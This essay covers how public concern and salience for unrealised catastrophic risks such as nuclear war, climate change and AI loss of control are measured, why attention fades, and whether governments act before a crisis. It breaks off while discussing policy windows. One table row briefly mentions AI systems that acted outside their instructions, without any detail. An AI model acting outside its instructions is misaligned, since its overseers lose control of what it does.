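# Public concern and policy influence for catastrophic risks that have not yet produced a crisis

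## What the terms mean and how concern is measured

A catastrophic risk is an event or process that could kill a large part of humanity or do lasting damage to civilisation. The usual examples are nuclear war, extreme warming, an engineered pandemic, a large asteroid impact, and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists, officials and campaigners have warned of some of these for decades, and none of these has happened. They therefore need public support and political attention for a very long time, often without any event that would show whether their warnings are right.

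Warnings about catastrophic risks that have not yet produced a crisis raise three questions: why their influence fades, how experts should present a distant risk to the public and policymakers, and when experts should revise a scenario that no event has tested. Arguments over all three go wrong early if "public concern" refers both to how worried people are about a risk and to how much that worry matters to them relative to their other concerns.

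### Concern, salience and policy influence

Concern is the belief that a risk is serious, as people report it when asked. Salience is the priority they give the risk relative to other issues, for example when they name the most important problem facing their country. Policy influence is a visible effect of a warning on agendas, budgets, laws or institutions.

The literature defines "salience" in different ways. *Who prioritises what*, a study of voters in Western Europe, defines it as how important an issue is to voters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), on how to talk to the public about AI risk, treats it as an issue's rank among the problems people see. Chatham House, the London policy institute, defines the public salience of nuclear weapons as the level of awareness and concern, which uses one word for both concern and priority. A reader who moves between these works can easily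 mistake a poll about worry for evidence about priority.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports both how likely voters think an AI catastrophe is and how high a priority they give AI. The magazine polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

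If 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2 percent did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else. Because of rounding, the overlap could be anywhere from 1 to 3 percent of voters, but across that range, believing that AI will probably end humanity had little bearing on whether a voter treated AI as a priority. Most of the people who did rank AI highly seem to have been concerned about something other than extinction, perhaps jobs.

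The headline's claim that the other quarter "don't care" is much less clear. Voters could choose only two issues, so one who would have put AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. A voter may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or believe that no politician can prevent it, and sensibly rank the cost of living first. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. That is plausible, but the two percentages alone are not enough to distinguish it from the other explanations.

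The salience of an issue can change while people's underlying worry about it does not. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the share of Americans who mentioned some part of the economy fell from 39 percent on September 7, 2001, to 20 percent on October 11, a month after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington. The economy had hardly recovered in those five weeks; people were naming a newer problem instead. Good Authority, a political science site, notes that a crisis can temporarily distract voters from an older issue even though nothing has eased the original complaint.

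Concern can also rise without much change in priority. In November 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, a survey of 2,538 American adults reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine found that 69 percent were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war within five years. That was eight points more than a year earlier and the highest figure since the survey began in 2018. Yet Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, still identifies low salience and low knowledge as characteristic of public attitudes to these weapons.

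Policy influence can arise without widespread public concern. Mian (2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to set up a study of the effects of nuclear war, the first since the 1980s. He ties the vote to the worries of governments, among them the 95 that have signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It did not follow a surge of concern among voters, at least in the United States, where Gallup (2026) does not list nuclear war as a separate answer in its monthly tally of problems. A study is a modest form of influence because it changes an agenda without changing any arsenal. Public support can also fail to influence policy. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 69 percent of Americans favoured a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, but no such pause followed.

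### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters can name a risk for respondents or wait for respondents to mention it, and the two methods produce very different results. Gallup uses the second method, asking "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and recording whatever people say. In July 2026, 28 percent of 1,200 adults said the government or poor leadership and 12 percent said immigration. Only 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change. Less than half a percent named computers and technology, as in every month of the year except April, when 1 percent did. Disease stayed below half a percent throughout, six years after COVID-19 spread around the world.

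In its April 2023 poll, YouGov gave Americans a list of nine possible causes of the end of the human race. Sixty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 53 percent about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change. Respondents could express concern about as many causes as they liked, and one in ten was concerned about all nine.

A list of rival issues falls between these two, because the respondent must choose, but only among items the pollster included. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives likely American voters 16 issues in random order and asks for the biggest and second biggest. In a poll covered by Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI came 29th on a longer list of 39, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. Results depend heavily on the rules for choosing.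 CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal*, from Stanford's centre for international security, cites a survey for the Red Cross in which global warming ranked only eighth among millennials' concerns but still drew 40 percent. Because the rules differ, comparing that figure with Gallup's 1 percent wouldn't show how much more millennials care.

The best evidence on wording comes from random assignment, where similar groups answer different versions of one question. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, ran three such experiments in late 2009. In the first, between 211 and 237 American adults answered each of four open-ended versions. These are the shares whose first answer fell under each heading:

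| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| Most serious future problem for the world, "if nothing is done to stop it" | 10% | 25% | 2% |

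Changing the question's wording turned climate and the environment from a rarely mentioned answer into the most common one, though the public's views had not changed. To find out which words mattered, Yeager and colleagues then tested twelve versions of the question on 3,486 people. Asking about the world instead of the country increased mentions of global warming or the environment by about 10 percentage points. Asking about the future added 6, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" added 2. Replacing "important" with "serious" made no detectable difference.

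The traditional question therefore makes people less likely to name any catastrophic risk, because it is about one country now, while most such risks are global and lie in the future. But the table also shows that more favorable wording does not raise the figure much for every risk. Nuclear weapons stayed at or below 3 percent in every version. People who readily say they are worried about nuclear war when a pollster brings it up rarely name it unprompted, even when asked about the future.

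A deeper difficulty with the traditional question is that it may not measure importance well. The political scientists Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers about the "most important problem" with answers about the "most important issue" and found them strikingly similar. Both mostly followed how bad a problem seemed at the time, and they conclude that there is still no good measure of importance. A risk that has not yet hurt anyone will almost inevitably score low on either question. A low score is good evidence that people don't count the risk among current problems, but weak evidence that they think it unimportant. Yeager and colleagues also found that 76 percent of Americans wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems.

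Concern about a named risk seems to depend less on how a poll is designed, at least in the one case where a pollster checked. YouGov's first poll on AI and extinction, of 20,810 American adults in April 2023, drew criticism because it put the question after two others, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". A second YouGov poll that month, of 1,000 adult citizens, moved the question about a pause later and asked first about human extinction from any cause. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible before asking how concerned they were. In the first poll, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned; in the second, 18 and 28 percent were. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

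In the same poll, only 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about the second should also be worried about the first. YouGov attributes the gap to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed possibility more likely than the broader one that contains it. Whether or not that is the right label, mentioning a cause seems to create some of the concern that the pollster records.

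Asking people whether they are concerned about a risk is also different from asking whether they think it is likely. In YouGov's figures, the two results were close for nuclear weapons (66 percent were concerned, and 70 percent thought they were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity) and for AI (46 and 44 percent). For an act of God, 62 percent thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but 42 percent were concerned about it, presumably because some believers expect such an end and do not dread it.

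The time frame in the question matters as much. In the same poll, 18 percent of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51 percent thought so for a thousand years. Days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults to check and extend the work, and asked about 10 and 50 years separately.

Comparing polls with different wording can't establish whether belief rose or fell, which requires repeating a question with the same wording. YouGov found in 2023 that 44 percent considered extinction by AI at least somewhat likely, and The Argument found in 2026 that 27 percent considered it likely. Other results fall between these levels or well above them. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes one of the higher results, from a survey by Yahoo and YouGov.

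Conditions in a survey question also call for caution. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards can still agree. Yeager and colleagues added "if nothing is done to stop it" for this reason, to include problems that people consider grave but expect society to avert.

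Some changes of wording make little difference. YouGov tested three versions of its question about a pause and found 57 percent support with no arguments, 61 percent with the supporters' argument and 60 percent with both sides' arguments. The firm concluded that wording had little effect. With about 330 people per version, the poll could easily have missed a real difference of five points, though it would probably have detected shifts as large as those in the climate experiment. Taking the two experiments together, big shifts seem to come from changing what people compare a risk with, and smaller ones from changing the tone, though I wouldn't treat this as a law.

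Sometimes concern is hard to measure because pollsters stop asking about it. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* notes that American pollsters often asked in the 1940s and 1950s whether people expected another war, but rarely did after 1963. A gap like that can look like fading public fear when it partly reflects pollsters' fading interest.

### What people have observed so far

The five risks differ in how much of the danger people have seen. An observed crisis is an event that causes the kind of harm people warned about, on roughly the same scale. A warning incident is an event in which part of a risk's mechanism operates but the catastrophe doesn't happen. An observed trajectory is a measured quantity on the causal path to the catastrophe, such as yearly emissions, that researchers can use to check a scenario.

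| Risk | What people have observed | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | An observed trajectory: decades of measured emissions and temperatures | The worst outcomes in the scenarios |
| Pandemics | Repeated observed crises, including the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19 | A global pandemic from a deliberately engineered pathogen |
| Nuclear war | Warning incidents since 1945, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 | A nuclear exchange between armed rivals |
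| Asteroid impact | A physical record of frequency, in craters and in counts of objects near Earth | A civilisation-threatening impact in recorded history |
| Loss of control over AI | Measured capabilities, and warning incidents in which systems acted outside their instructions | A catastrophe |

The labels depend on what the warning was about. COVID-19 counts as an observed crisis if the warning was about a pandemic of any kind, but at most as a warning incident if it was about an engineered one. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed what nuclear weapons do to cities, but not how a war between two nuclear powers would start or end. For AI, rising capability counts as an observed trajectory only if it leads toward losing control, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

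### Scenarios, forecasts and stress tests

Warnings also differ in what they claim about the future. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future under stated assumptions, with no probability implied. One example is RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate researchers used for years. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date and a stated or implied probability, such as "there is a 5 percent chance that a nuclear weapon kills people in war before 2035." A stress test is a deliberately severe scenario used to find where a system fails, regardless of how likely the scenario is. For example, the US Federal Reserve works out which large banks would run short of capital in a hypothetical deep recession, without predicting that one will occur.

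Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests can fail in different ways. If the date passes without the event, a forecast of near certainty loses credibility, while a forecast of 5 percent loses very little. A scenario stops being useful when its assumptions no longer fit the world, which can happen long before the year it describes. A stress test remains useful however many years pass without a crisis, provided the weakness it tests for could still exist. It therefore matters a great deal whether the public and the press can tell which of these an expert has offered them, and a vivid story about a particular year sounds like a forecast whatever its writer intended.

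## Why attention to a distant risk fades

The public rarely pays attention to a warning for long, however experts frame it. The American economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known explanation in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" for domestic problems in the United States. Public attention to a problem rises suddenly, stays high for a short time and then fades, although the problem is still largely unsolved. Downs attributed this cycle more to the interaction between the public and the news media than to changes in the problem itself.

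### Downs's five stages

The stages can vary in length, but Downs expected them to come almost always in the same order:

1. Before discovery, conditions are bad and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay no attention.
2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, suddenly alarms the public. People are also euphoric, because they believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
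3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Often the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit millions of people, as cars cause smog but give their owners mobility.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and some get bored. By then another issue is usually being discovered.
5. The issue enters a long limbo of low attention with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the period of alarm usually survive.

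People who cite Downs's cycle often leave out how it ends. He expected a problem that had gone through the cycle to receive more attention, effort and concern, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

Anthony Downs did not expect every problem to go through the "issue-attention cycle," in which public interest rises and then fades. The problems that do generally share three features. Only a minority suffers from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population in his examples, so most people have no daily reminder of it. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is, so it loses its place in the news.

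Catastrophic risks fit this description only partly. Downs was writing about problems like poverty and racism, which were hurting millions of people while the public paid little attention. A war between nuclear powers would hurt nearly everyone, but nobody suffers from it until it happens. As with poverty, most people have no daily reminder of the problem. But there is also no large group of victims to keep pressing the issue between waves of attention, so attention to a catastrophic risk should, if anything, fade faster than attention to poverty.

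Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review tests of Downs's propositions and discuss several objections: that he proposes too many stages, that he ignores how linked issues can raise or suppress attention to each other, and that he neglects how new institutions can sustain attention. The last two seem a little harsh, since Downs mentions both possibilities, though only briefly.

### Nuclear war: two waves and a long quiet

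Nuclear war is the longest test available, because Americans have feared it for some eighty years without a nuclear exchange. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), describes a first wave of alarm from about 1954 to 1963. Much of it concerned fallout, the radioactive debris from bomb tests. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began appearing in wheat and milk. By late that year, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. In 1961, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin, panicky requests for advice led the Kennedy administration to distribute 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

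Public attention to nuclear weapons declined soon after September 1963, when the Senate ratified a treaty that ended American and Soviet tests above ground but allowed them below it. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. In 1969 the most important of the test ban groups, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

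Boyer reports how many Americans in polls from these years named war as a leading problem, which measures salience. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Tom W. Smith, 2003) reports how many expected a world war within five years. Expecting a war is closer to concern than salience is, but not the same as concern.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | Named war as a leading problem |
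|---|---|---|
| Korean War (1950–53) | up to 76% | – |
| 1959 | 19% (August) | 64% |
| September 1961 | 53% | – |
| April 1963 | 24% | – |
| 1965 | – | 16% |
| 1969 | – | 2% (nuclear war only) |

The figures in the right-hand column are not strictly comparable. Boyer draws on two sources for 1959 and 1965, so the questions may not have matched, and respondents to the 1969 poll could list two or three problems. But the fall from 64 to 16 percent is larger than any shift that Yeager and colleagues produced by rewording the question, so wording alone probably can't account for it.

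In 1959, about two in three Americans named war as the most urgent problem, though only one in five expected a world war within five years. By contrast, the voters whom The Argument polled about AI in 2026 expected a catastrophe but did not make it a priority. One difference is that Americans in 1959 had traces of nuclear fallout in their milk, and their children practised for air raids at school.

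The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a warning incident of the most serious kind, but it held public attention only briefly. In August 1962, Cuba accounted for less than 2 percent of answers about the country's most important problem. By late September, after President Kennedy revealed that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were on the island, 24 percent of Americans named it. The figure reached 31 percent in November, just after the settlement, and had fallen to 3 percent by the following September.

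Expectations of war also fell, which is more surprising. In interviews with 547 residents of two Illinois communities between October 27 and November 4, 1962, 45 percent said the Cuban situation had made war with the Soviet Union less likely, and 28 percent said it had made war more likely. In April 1963, only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest level Smith records for the 1950s and 1960s. People seem to have concluded from the crisis that the two governments would back down before going to war, though they could as easily have concluded that the governments were willing to come very close to it.

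Downs's description of the rise and fall of attention fits this case better than his explanation of it. The alarm lasted most of a decade, longer than Downs would have expected, and euphoria came at the end, with the treaty, rather than at the beginning. Attention fell because people thought the problem was being solved. Boyer does not describe the public slowly discovering, as Downs would predict, that disarmament would cost too much.

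Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed fairly little over the four decades after Hiroshima, even as activism rose and fell. Some fear remained during the periods of little activism. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States on November 9, 1965, many people immediately assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

The second wave of disarmament activism began in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes it to contamination from nuclear power plants, the return of the Cold War and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to work on nuclear weapons again. By 1980, American groups were starting to unite behind a "freeze" on nuclear arms. Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago reports that 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack. The underlying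 worry had started growing before the activism did. Smith, in *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, found that concern about Russia and communism had risen steadily since the early 1970s, when there was little protest.

Concern about nuclear attack also rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the survey that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that year, the share of Americans extremely or somewhat concerned about a Russian nuclear attack on the United States rose from 60 to 71 percent. Even before the invasion, in a year when only 14 percent considered Russia the greatest threat to the country, a majority were concerned about such an attack.

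### Climate change: waves over a rising floor

Downs offered public interest in the environment as both an example of his cycle and a possible test of it. By about 1980, the issue had lost salience, as he predicted, but had kept public support. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution and ecology had largely disappeared from Americans' answers about the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection had held up.

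Attention to climate change has since come in waves. Hulme (2022), in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, lists four in the Western media: 1989 to 1991, 2006 to 2009, 2015 to 2016 and 2019 to 2021. He wrote this after the British channel Sky News moved its daily climate programme from prime time to mid-afternoon, about a year after launching it. One scheduling decision is weak evidence of a decline, but he also thought that protest movements such as Extinction Rebellion were losing energy. He expected further waves.

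The gaps between these waves shrank from 15 years to six and then to three, which doesn't look like a public gradually losing interest, though four waves are too few to establish a trend. The last three waves built up to major UN climate conferences in Copenhagen, Paris and Glasgow. Governments set those dates years ahead, so much of the rise and fall in attention may follow the diplomatic calendar rather than the weather or viewers' patience.

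Coverage of climate change can also peak when few people consider it a top priority. By Hulme's dating, the second wave of coverage peaked in late 2009, just before the Copenhagen conference. In the experiment by Yeager and colleagues at that time, 1 percent of Americans named climate change as the country's most important problem, the same share as in Gallup's slightly different poll of July 2026. By this measure, climate change seems never to have had much salience to lose, at least in the United States.

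Downs's claim that attention settles above its old level has more support from other measures. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that media coverage of climate change went through a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not fall back to its earlier lows. Institutions also last longer than media coverage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Hogwood 1985) found that the activity of American federal organisations peaked during the peak of public concern or just after it. Some policy comes much later. The United States concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first strategic arms agreements of 1972 during the quiet period that Boyer describes, although he thinks neither did much to slow the arms race.

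Climate change meets Downs's conditions more closely than nuclear war does. The activities that cause it benefit nearly everyone who drives a car or heats a house, and for most people in rich countries the harm has so far been mild or occasional. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs published by the London School of Economics, notes that the public can blame the fossil fuel industry and demand change from it without confronting itself, which it can't do with problems such as racism. That might prolong the early, enthusiastic stage, but probably not indefinitely, because the industry's customers would eventually notice the effect of those changes on their bills.

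### Boredom and familiarity

The simplest explanation for fading attention is that people get bored. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the first American plan for controlling atomic energy, warned in 1946 that familiarity would make the danger seem "less and less threatening". Downs also considers boredom a major cause, and Hulme quotes him as saying that the public can become bored with anything that does not threaten it immediately.

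Boredom doesn't easily explain why attention returns. Boyer makes a similar objection to "psychic numbing", the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's idea that people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face. Numbing may well occur, but people could have gone numb at any time after 1945, so it can't explain why Americans were frightened in 1961, indifferent in 1971 and frightened again in 1981. If people simply grew bored with the threat as time passed, the second wave of nuclear fear should have been weaker than the first, or not have come at all.

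A more convincing explanation is that attention fades when a danger stops producing anything new to see. Boyer calls this a loss of immediacy. After the 1963 test ban treaty, nuclear testing moved underground, the mushroom cloud became a visual cliché, and television had nothing to film. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, but the public no longer saw the explosions or breathed the fallout. This explanation can also explain why attention sometimes returns when a new, visible sign of danger appears.

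A vivid reminder of a distant risk may not hold people's attention for long. In 1970, two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed their students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the students were more opposed to nuclear war when tested immediately afterwards. Boyer compares them to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and speed up again a few miles later. He is guessing that the effect faded, since the sociologists tested the students only while the film was fresh in their minds.

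Discouragement is different from boredom, though Downs puts the two in the same stage. Hulme thinks discouragement helped end the 2019–21 climate wave. He argues that the belief that humanity is doomed and can do nothing about it leads to burn-out and apathy, and that news organisations can't keep such a story going. He gives no survey data for this. Discouraged people may remain very worried and stop paying attention for that reason.

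### Competition from other worries

A risk can also lose attention to another concern. The psychologist Elke Weber has popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worry about one threat falls when worry about another rises. The Vietnam War looks like a clear example. In the 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's two or three most important problems and 2 percent listed nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was the ninth item on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended.

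But the timing makes it hard to attribute the start of the decline to Vietnam. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was already describing the public's changed mood in January 1964, and the Student Peace Union collapsed that spring. The major American escalation in Vietnam didn't come until February 1965. A few campus activists had switched to Vietnam by the autumn of 1963, but most of the public can't have been preoccupied with it yet. The war probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had begun without it.

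The polls also can't show that Vietnam reduced anyone's worry about nuclear war, because they allowed only two or three answers. That limit makes worry look like a finite pool even if people can worry about any number of things.

During the Cuban missile crisis, fears about related dangers grew together, and worry about Cuba did not displace worry about war. Mentions of foreign affairs as the most important problem rose from 35 percent in August 1962 to 72 percent in November. In November, 31 percent of people named Cuba, 21 percent named the threat of war or the Cold War in general, and 7 percent named Russia. Concern about domestic problems presumably fell.

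The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a better opportunity to test the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, because it was a major new worry with no direct connection to the climate. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British residents before the pandemic and again a few months into it, and found little evidence that their concern about climate change had diminished. Sisco and colleagues measured worry and attention separately. As the pandemic took up more attention, climate change received less, but people who became more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about the climate. Attention therefore seems to be limited, and worry much less so, which makes "finite pool of attention" a better description of these results.

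### The economy and political leaders

Concern itself sometimes falls. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined many American polls from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern about climate change and examined what changed it. The state of the economy and political leaders' signals about the issue ("elite cues") had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely depended on the economy and elite cues. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion.

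This is the most direct evidence that concern can decline even if the risk has not. But it covers only one country in one decade, and nine years of quarterly data give only 36 data points. The deep recession that began in late 2007 overlapped with growing hostility to climate policy among Republican politicians, and with so little data it is hard to be sure how much each contributed to the decline.

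The elite-cues explanation fits the nuclear case reasonably well. Kennedy went on television in May 1961 to call for a national shelter programme and gave a more alarming speech a few weeks later. By September, 53 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years. After 1963 the government played down civil defence, and later in the decade it began to promote deterrence, the theory that large nuclear arsenals prevent war by making it suicidal. Boyer thinks this helped to calm people. But Kennedy gave those speeches because of a real confrontation over Berlin, which would surely have frightened Americans anyway. We cannot observe the same crisis without the speeches, so we cannot tell how much they added to the fear.

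The economy explains much less of the decline in concern about nuclear war. Americans lost interest in the mid-1960s, when the economy was booming. If prosperity freed people to worry about distant dangers, their concern should have grown.

### Relief after governments act

The last explanation is that people turn away because they believe somebody is dealing with the problem. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien formalised part of this idea in 1995 with his "thermostatic" model of opinion and policy. In its simplest form, the public's demand for more policy equals the amount it wants minus the amount it already has:

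demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose the public wants 10 units of climate policy and has 4, so it demands 6 more. If the government raises policy to 8, the public will demand only 2 more, even though it is just as worried and still wants 10. If the government overshoots to 12, the public will demand less, just as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is too warm. The model predicts that success will weaken the public pressure that produced it. A pollster who asks only whether the government should do more will find that support has fallen, although people still want the same amount of policy.

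Real improvement can also lower concern. Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared American states and found that concern about water pollution fell where policy was accompanied by measurably cleaner water. The public in those states had good reason to worry less. With a catastrophic risk, the public can't observe a comparable improvement, so it has to judge from treaties and summits whether the danger has receded.

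The test ban shows how misleading those signs can be. Boyer told Studio C Chicago that the treaty and the arms control talks after it gave millions of Americans the sense that "this issue is under control". Meanwhile, both superpowers kept building and improving their weapons. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster".

The relief was partly reasonable. Boyer himself acknowledges that the chance of war depends on relations between the powers as well as on the size of their arsenals, and relations had improved. Expectations of war had also fallen to 24 percent by April 1963, months before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that part of the decline. The treaty did end most of the fallout that had originally frightened people. Many Americans in the 1950s may have wanted clean milk more than disarmament, in which case it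 was reasonable to stop protesting once they got it. The movement against nuclear war had drawn much of its support from people worried about a present harm, and it lost that support when the harm ended.

### When concern falls and when only salience does

When people become bored with a risk or distracted by other issues, the risk becomes less salient, but they have no good reason to decide that it has become smaller. They stop bringing it up and reading about it, but still call it serious when a pollster asks. The pandemic studies support this for climate change, and the American environmental polls of the 1970s followed the same pattern.

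Relief gives people a reason to be less concerned only if they conclude that the danger itself has shrunk. In 1962 and 1963, it probably reduced both concern and salience. In the thermostatic model, demand for new policy falls, but concern can stay the same. According to Brulle and colleagues, economic conditions and elite cues also predict a loss of concern, though I'm less confident that this holds in countries other than the United States, since their parties may be less sharply divided over the climate. The public can also lose trust in a warning when its predicted date passes, but none of these four explanations depends on that.

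Concern should be easier to revive when a risk has only lost salience than when people have been reassured, because people still believe in the danger and a focusing event (a sudden, visible, harmful event) or a political campaign can remind them of it. Reassured people need evidence that the danger has returned or never went away. With nuclear weapons in the 1970s, that took most of a decade.

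## Whether governments act before a crisis

The loss of public attention would matter less if governments dealt with catastrophic risks anyway. Many people who study these risks doubt that they will, and expect serious policy only after a disaster. The argument behind that view has three premises:

1. Voters do not reward politicians for preventing disasters.
2. A danger reaches the top of the political agenda only when an event puts it there.
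3. Officials respond to voters and to the agenda, and to little else.

If all three premises hold, a government will neglect a risk until the disaster happens, which may be too late in the case of nuclear war or the loss of control over AI. The argument also leads some people to hope that a smaller disaster will come first and alert everyone to the danger. That would help only if governments respond well to crises, which the premises don't establish.

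### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence that voters ignore prevention is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and contingency planning. They added up each county's spending in the three years before an election and tested whether the president's party gained votes where spending had risen. They controlled for each county's usual politics, the national swing, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

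Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness spending nevertheless prevented more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.1 percent. Damage was around seventy times larger than preparedness spending, so each dollar saved about $7 within one cycle. They put the lifetime saving per dollar at about $15, after discounting future benefits and allowing for wear and tear.

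The often-repeated $15 figure is less certain than it looks. The margin of error on the underlying estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13 saved in the first cycle per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project funded would probably save less. Even at $1.60, the spending would pay for itself within four years.

Federal spending moved in the direction that voters rewarded:

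| Spending per person in the three years before the election | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness, excluding firefighting | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |

Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that criticism had pushed them towards relief. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics complained that the government had failed to help the victims, and said much less about its failure to prepare. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party. This evidence supports the premise that officials respond to electoral pressure.

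The finding is weaker evidence that voters don't want prevention. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, gained the president's party no more votes than preparedness spending did. Perhaps voters reward only money they receive themselves. Very little preparedness money is paid to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if it were.

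*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government, a clear majority preferred prevention. Hearing arguments for relief reduced support for prevention only modestly. An online survey in the second year of a pandemic might exaggerate this preference. But Gilens and colleagues found strong support again in 2023, and voters passed ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as those on other subjects.

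The two sets of results are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows an event already on the news, but few people know who paid for a levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study consistent with this explanation, which found that opposition to preparedness spending came from missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than from lack of personal experience of disasters. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which American state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

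So the first premise should be that voters don't reward prevention they can't see. That leaves more room for policy before a crisis, because publicity might win some of the support that a disaster would. But these surveys asked about floods, storms and epidemics, which Americans have seen many times. Support for preventing them may not extend to a danger that nobody has experienced, and voters who approve of prevention may not make it a priority at an election.

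### How an event opens a window

The second premise draws on two theories of how governments choose what to work on. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely apart from one another. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, and usually closes soon afterwards. Thomas Birkland studied how focusing events such as earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents open such windows. In his account, these events are fairly rare, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time.

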